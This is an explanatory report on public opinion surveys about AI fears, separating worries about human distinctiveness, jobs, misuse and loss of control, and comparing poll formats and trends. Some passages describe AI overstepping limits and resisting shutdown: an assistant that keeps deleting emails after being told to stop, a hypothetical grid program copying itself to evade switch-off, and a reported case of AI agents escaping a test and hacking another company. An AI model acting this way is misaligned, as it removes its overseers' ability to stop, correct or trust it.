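# Public fears about human distinctiveness and about losing control of AI

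## Four worries about AI and why they can come apart

Pollsters and academics have been asking the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and concluded that people in the United States and Britain may be more concerned than optimistic about its effects. It is harder to tell what they are concerned about, because a single question about "concern" combines different worries. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is worrying may be thinking of machines that write songs, a job at risk, a scam or an AI takeover.

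Everyday language also combines these worries. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain found in *Are the Robots Taking Over?* (2024) that talk of "robots taking over" expresses fears about job losses, biased decisions and misalignment, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human values. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in the UK how they would describe AI to a friend. One wrote "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it", which could be about work or about human dignity. Another feared that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", which could be about disobedient machines or about a life spent following an app's suggestions.

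Four worries recur in the research. The distinctiveness worry is that AI erodes what makes humans special, such as creativity, meaning, dignity or moral standing. An amateur songwriter might feel it when a generated song moves her as much as anything she has written, and she wonders what her talent was worth. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) traces this worry to the belief that human thought and moral capacity are the "final bastion of humanness". To people who believe this, a machine that seems creative or empathic seems to intrude on something that belongs to humans.

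The job worry is that AI will take people's work, income or occupational status. A translator has this worry when her clients start sending her machine translations to correct at half the old rate. The misuse worry is that people will use AI to harm others, for example through scams, surveillance or weapons. A father has this worry after a stranger calls him using a copy of his daughter's voice and asks for money.

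The loss-of-control worry is that AI systems will act against human wishes and that people will be unable to stop or correct them. In a small version, an office worker tells a software assistant to stop deleting old emails, but it continues, and the worker wonders what a much stronger system would do. The worker can still uninstall the assistant, whereas the full worry concerns cases with no remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

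### Cases that separate the worries

None of the four worries follows from another, because for each one it is easy to invent a case that gives grounds for that worry but not for the other three.

Suppose a town library installs a machine that writes poems. It starts and stops when visitors tell it to, and readers like its poems better than human ones. Nobody in the town ever earned money from poetry, and nobody uses the machine to deceive anyone. The local poets may still feel that they have lost something. Readers have already preferred AI poems in at least one experiment. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that readers who did not know the source of a set of poems rated the AI-written ones 5.30 on average on a seven-point scale and the human ones 4.18. They guessed the source correctly only 47.3% of the time, slightly below chance. The experiment used just ten poems, so the gap in ratings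 may partly reflect which ones the experimenters picked. But the readers also judged their own favourites to be human work 73% of the time, against 52% for the rest, which suggests that people can go on crediting humans with the best poems until someone corrects them.

If a program that balances the load on an electricity network copied itself to other computers and went on routing power whenever its engineers tried to switch it off, they would have good reason to worry about losing control, especially if they could not follow how it worked. But the program would have no language, face or manner, and hardly anyone believes that load balancing is what makes people special, so it would give people little reason to worry about human distinctiveness.

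The second case fails to separate the two worries if what sets humans apart is being in charge, because every escape from control is then also a blow to human distinctiveness. The library machine still separates them, because it leaves people in charge. Being in charge also seems a poor account of what people value in being human. The citizens of a conquered nation lose control of their country but keep their dignity and moral standing.

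Misuse can be the only worry, as when a fraud ring uses a fully obedient system to clone a voice and write a plausible story. The system does harm because it obeys, so one that sometimes refused its owners would do less damage. Job loss can be a worry without misuse or loss of control, as when an ordinary accounting program replaces twelve clerks but stops on command and breaks no law.

Specialists make the same distinction between the gang and the runaway program. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks partly by whether a human or an AI system causes them and whether the harm is intended. The 2026 edition covers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It attributes 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and classifies the rest as mixed or unclear.

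The points above concern what could happen and what a person could believe without contradiction. An anxious person may well have all four worries at once, and surveys are needed to find out whether people tend to.

### Where the worries meet

Some common phrases can refer to two different worries, and "losing human agency" causes the most confusion. It can describe a man who asks a chatbot which flat to rent, what to cook and how to apologise to his sister, but who could stop tomorrow. It can also describe people in a world run by machines, who would have no such choice. Slattery and colleagues put both under one heading, which covers people delegating key decisions and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control, although they list AI that pursues its own goals separately. They also use a term from psychology, the "jingle jangle" fallacies, for using one word for different risks or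 different words for the same risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two worries more clearly, classing loss of control as a malfunction and dependence on AI as a risk to personal autonomy, with early evidence that dependence weakens critical thinking.

The line between these worries is not perfectly sharp. If hospitals left drug doses to software for thirty years, until no pharmacist could calculate one, there would be no clear way to regain control, even if the software had never acted against anyone's wishes. That would fit the safety report's definition of lost control, but it would not involve a machine that resists, which is the part most people would find frightening.

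People also talk about control when they are worried about companies and governments. In the UK survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one explained that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". This complaint is about which humans hold power, but a poll question about whether people feel "in control" of AI will capture both it and fears of runaway machines.

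Misuse and loss of control overlap when a person releases an AI system that nobody can then recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems by humans as one route to loss of control.

Losing a job, likewise, can mean losing income or losing standing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, records four speakers who reason that work gives people identity and purpose, so displaced workers face a crisis that money and leisure cannot fully resolve. Their worry about jobs includes a worry about human distinctiveness. Worries about income and standing can even move in opposite directions. In experiments by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, some participants imagined other people losing their jobs and others imagined losing their own. Most preferred that other workers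 be replaced by humans, but most preferred to lose their own job to a robot, according to Boston University's summary, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot over being replaced by a human?* (2019). *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019) attributes this to replacement by a machine threatening a person's sense of self less, and their economic future more, than replacement by a human. Participants only imagined these dismissals, and real ones may feel different.

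Interviews also show that workers can expect AI to benefit them in one way and harm them in another. In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 employees. Those in information technology and healthcare expected AI to improve their working hours but harm their social image, because outsiders would assume that the AI did most of the work. Service workers expected no improvement in their hours but a higher social standing, because others would see them working with AI. The sample is too small to show how common these expectations are.

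### Cave and Dihal's four fears

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, published the best-known earlier attempt to classify hopes and fears about AI. They studied English-language stories about intelligent machines and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of living forever brings the fear of inhumanity, in which people become more machine than human. Freedom from drudgery brings obsolescence, the gratification of every desire brings alienation from other people, and dominance through powerful weapons brings an uprising, in which the weapons turn on their owners. With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they then asked 1,078 people in the UK to rate all eight ideas from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and to rate how likely each was. The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 on the first scale as concern and 8 to 10 on the second as "likely".

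| Fear | What respondents read, in paraphrase | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhumanity | AI alters our bodies until we are more machine than human | 38% | 12% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation | We come to prefer AI's company to that of people | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 45% | 30% |

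Uprising is closest to the loss-of-control worry, though the survey wording also covers computers that are more powerful than their owners but still obey them. Obsolescence is closest to the job worry, but its wording also mentions relationships and socialising, so it is unclear how much of the 51% concerns work. Cave and colleagues attribute this overlap with alienation to an oversight. Inhumanity and alienation are both close to the distinctiveness worry, but neither describes its most familiar form, in which a machine does well what people thought only people could do.

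The four fears do not include misuse, which appears instead under one of the hopes, dominance. The survey described dominance positively, as AI providing smarter weapons that strengthen "our" military, but twice as many respondents were concerned (34%) as excited (17%). The paper's suggested explanations are that people may not identify with their military or may object to machines that kill. Some parts of the scheme have also held up better than others. In 2019 only 18% thought alienation likely, but by 2026 AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, according to the safety report.

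### Samples, correlations and coefficients

Three technical ideas are necessary for reading the evidence on these worries. The first is the representative sample, a group of respondents that matches the population on chosen features. The UK survey used an online panel that matched the country on geography and key demographics, and its analysts then weighted the answers. If pensioners were a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, for example, each pensioner's answer would count double. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), recruited 500 people in each country, representative on age and gender. A sample matched only on those features may still contain too many graduates or too many people who are comfortable online. Chance adds further error, up to about three percentage points either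 way for a random sample of 1,000 and more than four for 500. Dreksler and colleagues stress that the wording, order and timing of questions also shift the results.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose five people rate three worries from 1 to 5.

| | Job | Loss of control | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
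| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The average in every column is 3. To compare the first two columns, we multiply each person's distances from the average on the two worries. Ana's distances are -2 and -1, so her product is 2. The five products (2, 2, 0, 0 and 4) add up to 8. Dividing by 10, the largest total possible for columns with this much spread, gives r = 0.8. The products for job and distinctiveness add up to 0, so those two worries are uncorrelated in this group.

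A correlation does not measure how worried people are. If all five people raised their loss-of-control score by two points, r would still be 0.8. Two different worries can also be highly correlated, for example because some people pick high numbers for everything. Researchers with many such correlations often use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain them.

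The last tool is the standardised regression coefficient. A regression predicts one answer, such as support for a law, from several others at once. Each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one of those other answers rises by one unit and the rest stay fixed. Standardising means measuring each answer in standard deviations, roughly the typical distance from the average, which allows comparison between questions that used different scales.

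Holding the other worries fixed can remove the link between one worry and support for a policy. Suppose support for a law correlates at 0.5 with the loss-of-control worry and at 0.4 with the job worry, and the two worries correlate at 0.8, as in the table. With two predictors, the coefficient for loss of control is (0.5 - 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 - 0.8²), which is 0.5. For the job worry it is (0.4 - 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 - 0.8²), which is 0. People who worry more about jobs still support the law more, but only because they also tend to worry more about loss of control.

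In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. That share fell by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought AI was to automate their job. Jacobs adds that the model cannot establish the direction of causation, because pessimists might both settle for less and expect automation.

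### What separate worries mean for policy

In the same survey, of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The others leaned towards purpose, community or status, and a fifth of workers would turn down a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary to stay in their job. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after a large AI shock to employment and still fail to replace the other things work gave people. The offer was hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, an AI developer, supported the survey, but the result was similar across income groups, which makes it hard to dismiss as a preference of the well paid.

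Better technology overcomes some objections to AI but not others. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about a sample of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with AI that outperforms people at lower cost. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the share of occupations that the public would let AI automate rose from 30% to 58%. Objections to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. A developer who assumed that all resistance came from doubts about quality would keep improving a product that people reject on principle.

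A measure that eases one worry can also worsen another or leave it unaddressed. Making a system more obedient eases the loss-of-control worry but also makes the system more useful to the fraud ring. Training it to refuse harmful orders hampers the ring, but then the system sometimes overrules its user. A law that reserved therapy and ministry for humans would protect those jobs and something of what people find special in them, but it would not stop the program on the electricity network from copying itself.

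## What polls with fixed answers find

Most headline figures about public fear of AI come from closed questions, in which people choose among answers a pollster wrote in advance. These questions are quick to answer and easy to count, and pollsters can repeat them word for word a year later. They also limit which worries can appear in the results. If a list includes job loss, deepfakes and surveillance but not human dignity, someone very worried about dignity will either appear unworried or choose the closest option.

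Pollsters mostly use four question formats. On a concern scale, respondents read about one danger and say how concerned they are, usually from "very" to "not at all". On a tick list, they mark every danger that concerns them. In a forced choice, they pick the worse of two dangers, and in a ranking, they name their top two or three. Much of the apparent disagreement among recent polls comes from differences in format.

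### Two long lists of dangers

The Anthropic Public Record is a survey commissioned by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, ticked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic's (2026) figures include anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher.

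By that count, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Job loss ranked first in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Respondents named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Only the top three harms worried a majority, and every harm worried at least a quarter, so the share worried about rogue AI must be between 25% and 50%.

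Anthropic has an interest in these answers. It sells the technology, chose the 20 harms, and used its announcement of the results to promote its own proposals for AI policy. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and some of the findings are unflattering. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. It is also hard to say which results would serve Anthropic. It might prefer to find that people mostly have familiar fears, but its chief executive has publicly called for AI companies to slow down, and widespread terror of rogue AI would have supported that call.

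A few months later, YouGov asked 1,099 adult US citizens about a similar set of dangers in a different way (*AI*, 2026). Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, each respondent rated a random ten of 15 dangers on a concern scale. The table shows nine of the 15.

| Danger | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
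| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Diminished human creativity and drive | 50% | 78% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Help for criminal activities | 39% | 69% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |

In this survey, job replacement ranked eleventh of the 15 dangers by the share of respondents who were very concerned, although both surveys drew their respondents from YouGov's panel. The ranking also depends on which answers are counted. Political propaganda is third if only "very concerned" counts, but tied for tenth if "somewhat concerned" is included. Only about 730 people rated each danger, so the margin of error is near five points and the middle of either ranking is uncertain.

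### Jobs

Americans are much more likely to expect AI to cost jobs in general than to fear for their own. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% expected the total number of jobs to fall, but 36% of people in work were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cost them their own job, hours or pay. In September 2026, 27% of workers told the polling company Gallup that they worried technology could make their job obsolete, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

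Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys by University of Pennsylvania researchers. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,330 adults how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI, and 29% were worried. That total includes the 30% of the sample who were not working. Among everyone else, the share was 29 out of 70, or about 41%. This is well above Gallup's 27%, probably in part because losing some hours is less severe and more likely than having a whole job become obsolete.

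In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work with AI or show them its limits. People who feel secure may also be more willing to use AI, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The share who worried was nearly ten points higher among postgraduates than among people with a high school education or less, a difference that experience does not explain. Anthropic suggests that postgraduates' work overlaps more with what AI can do.

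### Misuse and loss of control

Many of the polls on loss of control date from September and October 2026, when the subject was in the news. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger to humanity. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

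Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, and 12% had no opinion.

The 73% figure covers more than the fear of losing control of AI. Someone would answer "concerned" whether they feared that a system would resist its makers or that a terrorist would use an obedient one to design a pathogen, since either could threaten human survival. The forced-choice question separates the two dangers, and respondents clearly chose misuse more often.

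CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In that poll, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw little or no risk.

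In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Importance ratings are a weak guide to fear, because people can think human control is very important without expecting to lose it, and they can give every goal the top rating. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that losing his job to self-driving trucks was his number one concern, and then brought up *The Terminator*. He was clearly more worried about his job, but he could have rated both goals "extremely important".

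The word "control" also covers milder things than runaway machines. In YouGov's spring survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, but only 18% were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their own lives, and that 61% wanted more control. Most Americans therefore want more control over AI, but they may only want to switch off a feature on their phone.

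Beliefs about how AI works may help explain why more people pick misuse in the forced choice. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025, in which 41.5% agreed and 33.3% disagreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Someone who believes this has good reason to fear criminals who use AI but little reason to fear AI itself. The survey came before the incidents of 2026, and the belief may have weakened since.

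In April 2026, King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI. Nearly half (48%) would rather avoid technologies based on AI, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, while 28% disagreed. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. The statement about being afraid didn't specify a danger, so the 41% may combine all four worries.

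### Why the order changes with the format

A made-up example shows how the same opinions can produce several different rankings of the dangers. Suppose 100 people fall into three groups, and the members of each group agree on how much each danger worries them, from 0 to 10.

| Group | Jobs | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 35 people | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 25 people | 2 | 3 | 6 |

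Concern scales favor mild but widespread worries, while rankings favor intense worries even if fewer people have them. In a hypothetical example, people call themselves at least somewhat concerned about a risk if their worry scores 4 or more, but tick it on a list only if their worry scores 7 or more. A concern scale puts loss of control first at 100%, followed by misuse at 75% and jobs at 40%. A tick list puts misuse first at 75% and jobs second at 40%, and nobody ticks loss of control. When asked for their single biggest worry, 40% choose jobs, 35% misuse and 25% loss of control. In a forced choice between misuse and loss of control, 75% choose misuse, although everyone is at least somewhat concerned about loss of control.

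Quinnipiac's two results are compatible in the same way. Of every 100 adults, 73 were concerned about human survival and 27 were unconcerned or gave no answer. In the forced choice, 52 chose misuse. Even if all 27 were among them, the other 25 must have come from the 73. So at least a quarter of the public is concerned that AI could threaten human survival but even more concerned about what people will do with it. Reporting only one of the two figures would make the public seem either more or less worried about runaway AI than it is.

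The difference between the two long lists of dangers also seems to be partly an effect of format. On YouGov's scale, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about job replacement, while 64% were worried about job loss on the Public Record's tick list, a gap of 12 points. For crime, the figures were 69% on the scale and at most 50% on the tick list, a gap of at least 19 points. The gap was at least 25 points for surveillance, and 29 points between deepfakes on the scale and misinformation on the tick list. Job loss tops the tick list because its share falls least between the two formats. People asked to tick what concerns them *personally* probably think of their own lives, where losing a salary comes to mind sooner than a surveillance state. The wording of the items and the dates of the polls also differed, so format does not explain the whole gap.

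Concern about AI looks weakest when polls ask people to rank it against other issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Only about 2% of voters therefore thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly, so about two-thirds of those who ranked it highly had some other reason. The title's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter may sincerely fear extinction and still name the price of food, which has to be paid for this week and which politicians have promised to act on.

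Among polls that use the same format, wording can change the result by tens of points. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov's spring survey found 45% concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat) that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. Part of the gap comes from the "not sure" option, which 18% of YouGov's respondents chose. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to about 54%. Quinnipiac's softer wording and six months of alarming news must each account for some of the remaining 20 points, but these two polls are not enough to separate their effects.

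A comment under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the wording of YouGov's question probably biases the answers. Respondents who had never considered the end of humanity until the pollster mentioned it may feel that "not at all concerned" sounds careless. Another YouGov survey, from March 2026, gives this some support. When the question was about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, with no mention of AI, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI. Some of these people may have been thinking of AI anyway, but others may have had another technology in mind, such as nuclear weapons. Part of the 45% may therefore be a general unease about the future that people would express about any danger a pollster named.

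| Poll | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and NORC, October 2026 | Rated how important it is that government keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Rated concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Politico, reported by Landymore, September 2026 | Judged the chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% moderate or higher |
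| YouGov, March to April 2026 | Rated concern that AI will end the human race | 45% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Chose between harm by AI agents and harm by humans using AI | 33% agents |
| The Argument, reported by Jain, May to June 2026 | Said whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| The Argument, reported by Jain, May to June 2026 | Named their top two political issues | 6% AI |

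An advocate could pick almost any number from 6% to 80% from this table and defend it. The safest comparisons are between dangers that the same people rated in the same format. Anthropic asked respondents to rank their top three hopes for AI but to tick and rate their fears, and it warns that the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

### Creativity, dignity and purpose

Few poll questions cover human distinctiveness. One of YouGov's 15 dangers concerns human creativity, and one of the 13 areas of life in Annenberg's question about AI's likely impact was the creative arts. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked Americans about 15 aspects of life and society and listed eight leading concerns, including privacy (66%) and employment (55%). The closest to distinctiveness were relationships with others (46%) and basic human rights (41%). All three lists include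 jobs, but none of their results is about purpose or whether people would feel less special beside a machine that could do what they do.

Pew came closest to the subject in June 2025, when it asked how the increased use of AI would affect four human abilities. It found that 53% expected people to get worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected them to get better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% expected people to get worse and 5% expected them to get better. Another question found that 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own. All of these questions are about abilities declining, but people can also worry that an ability will matter less. The songwriter who is moved by a generated song can still write as well as before, but she worries that her ability no longer counts for much. Pew's 53% might include her, but it would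 also include a teacher whose pupils hand in chatbot essays, so the figure doesn't separate the two worries.

The same goes for cognitive dependency, second on the Public Record's list. About a fifth of people worried about it would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those not worried. The worried group seem to be thinking about other people, or about the future.

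Eom and colleagues may have used the most direct wording. In their survey, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". People could agree because they think AI blurs what it means to be human, or because it is getting hard to tell whether a video or a caller is real, which is closer to the worry about misuse. In the same survey, 59.4% agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, but only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, so people can evidently feel that something is out of place without wanting to forbid it.

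Other polls touch the subject indirectly. In Pew's survey, 73% did not want AI to give religious advice at all, and 66% did not want it to judge whether two people could fall in love. These answers could reflect a belief that faith and love belong to humans, or just a low opinion of AI's competence. The steady objections to automating the clergy in the study by Friis and Riley support the first explanation, at least for religion. In YouGov's spring survey, 55% said that AI systems should have no legal rights or protections even if they became conscious, and 14% said that they should. That suggests many people want to keep moral standing for humans, but the question was about law, and people can oppose legal rights for AI without being worried.

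Younger people are more pessimistic than older people on these closely related questions. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 43% expected AI to have a negative impact on the creative arts and 22% a positive one. The negative share was 53% among people under 30 and 32% among those 65 and over. Pew found a similar gap on creative thinking, which 61% of under-30s and 42% of the oldest group expected to get worse. The gap would run the other way if worry about human distinctiveness came from people attached to an older way of life.

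Pollsters could ask a cleaner question: if AI wrote songs as good as the best human ones, would human songwriting matter less to you? The scarcity of such questions reflects the choices of questionnaire writers, since people readily mention the erosion of human abilities when Pew asks for reasons in their own words.

### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

Comparing different polls over time is risky. YouGov (2026) found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the Associated Press and NORC reported 64% in October. In both polls 27% thought the pace was about right, and most of the difference is in the share who called it too slow, which was 2% in May and 8% in October. This could easily come from how the two organisations recruit people and offer the options, rather than a change in opinion. Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that long-run,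 comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Only identical questions from the same pollster are good evidence of change, and the table lists those that span 2025 and 2026.

| Question, in paraphrase | Pollster | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me more concerned than excited | McClain and Park | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
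| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |
| AI will make my own job obsolete | Quinnipiac | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
| Technology could make my job obsolete | Gallup | 20% | 27% (September) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac | 69% (April) | 74% (March) |
| Those leading AI development do not represent my interests | Quinnipiac | 37% (April) | 47% (March) |

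The Quinnipiac figures come from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's (2026) list of trends. Worry about jobs grew most clearly. When Quinnipiac first asked in April 2025, its headline for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that Americans expected job losses but did not think their own jobs would disappear. Eleven months later, most workers still did not expect to lose their own jobs, but fear of this had risen by nine percentage points and expectations of general job loss by fourteen. Gallup and Pew found similar increases. In Pew's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30.

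The trend in general concern is harder to judge, because concern jumped in Quinnipiac's polling but barely changed in Pew's. Pew's question offers "equally concerned and excited" as a third answer (Pew Research Center, 2026), and 37% chose it in 2026. Someone who moves from mild optimism to mild pessimism can keep choosing that answer, but would have to switch sides on Quinnipiac's question, which asks people to choose between harm and good. Pew's total also stayed steady because changes in different age groups offset each other. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% among under-30s and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Pew's one large national shift, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

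The alarming news of summer 2026 barely changed answers to general questions about AI. Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life was two points lower in September than in March. Reuters/Ipsos found 39% saying that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a change that the poll's three-point margin of error could explain. In Annenberg's two surveys, mostly of the same people, the share expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 41.9% in February and March to 39.5% in June and July, also within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise, from 49% to 61%.

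There is little trend data on the fear of losing control of AI. Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for its survival question. The longest comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which tracks concern that AI will cause the end of humanity. That concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, leaving a 17-point gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a broader question and reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious that same month. The party gap may have been widening for some time while national averages held steady, since a rise in one party's worry can offset a fall in the other's.

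None of the repeated poll questions is about creativity, dignity or purpose, so there is no comparable trend data on fears about human distinctiveness. This means there is no trend line to support claims that AI has made people feel less special since 2025, or that they have got used to it.

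## What people say in their own words

Open-ended questions let people name worries that pollsters didn't list. The largest collection of such answers comes from Anthropic, which also commissioned the Public Record. For one week in December 2025, the company invited people with Claude accounts to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears about AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

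### An AI interviewer and an AI classifier

The interviewer was a version of Claude that worked through a set list of questions and improvised follow-ups to each answer. It first asked what AI would do for the person if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had already taken a step in that direction. To learn about worries, it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

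Classifiers built on Claude then labelled the transcripts. Each person received one label for their main hope and any number for their worries. People raised 2.3 worries on average, and about 11% raised none. The table shows nine of the 13 main labels.

| Label | Share | What it covers, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, errors, the burden of checking |
| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | Lost jobs, inequality, stagnant wages |
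| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, passive humans, forced adoption |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Lost skills, weaker critical thinking |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda, no shared reality |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Mass surveillance, exploitation of personal data |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Hacking, scams, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | AI replacing creative work or life purpose |
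| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable or misaligned AI, human extinction |

With so many interviews, chance alone moves these percentages by less than half a point. Classifier errors could matter more, especially for rare worries. If the classifier wrongly attached the existential risk label to 2% of the people who never raised the subject, those errors would account for almost 2 of the 6.7 percentage points.

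The interviewees also differ from the general public. They already used Claude and chose to spend time telling it about their lives, and the classifier rated 67% of them as positive about AI. In Pew's June 2025 survey, only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned. Among the interviewees, 11.7% worried that AI would be too restricted, the same share as worried about meaning and creativity. A random sample of the public seems unlikely to raise the worry about restriction so often.

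The order of the questions probably affected the answers too. Someone who has just wished for shorter working hours and is then asked what could spoil that vision will think of unreliable software sooner than of an AI that escapes its makers. This may be partly why unreliability came first and existential risk last.

Anthropic highlights East Asia's worries about loss of meaning (13%) and cognitive atrophy (18%). Governance came up in 12% of interviews there and surveillance in 7%, the lowest shares of any region. In North America 18% raised governance, and in Western Europe 17% raised surveillance. Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry more about who owns and controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about what using it does to a person. But East Asia's 13% for loss of meaning is barely above the worldwide 11.7%, and the region stands out mainly because people there mentioned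 governance and surveillance less often.

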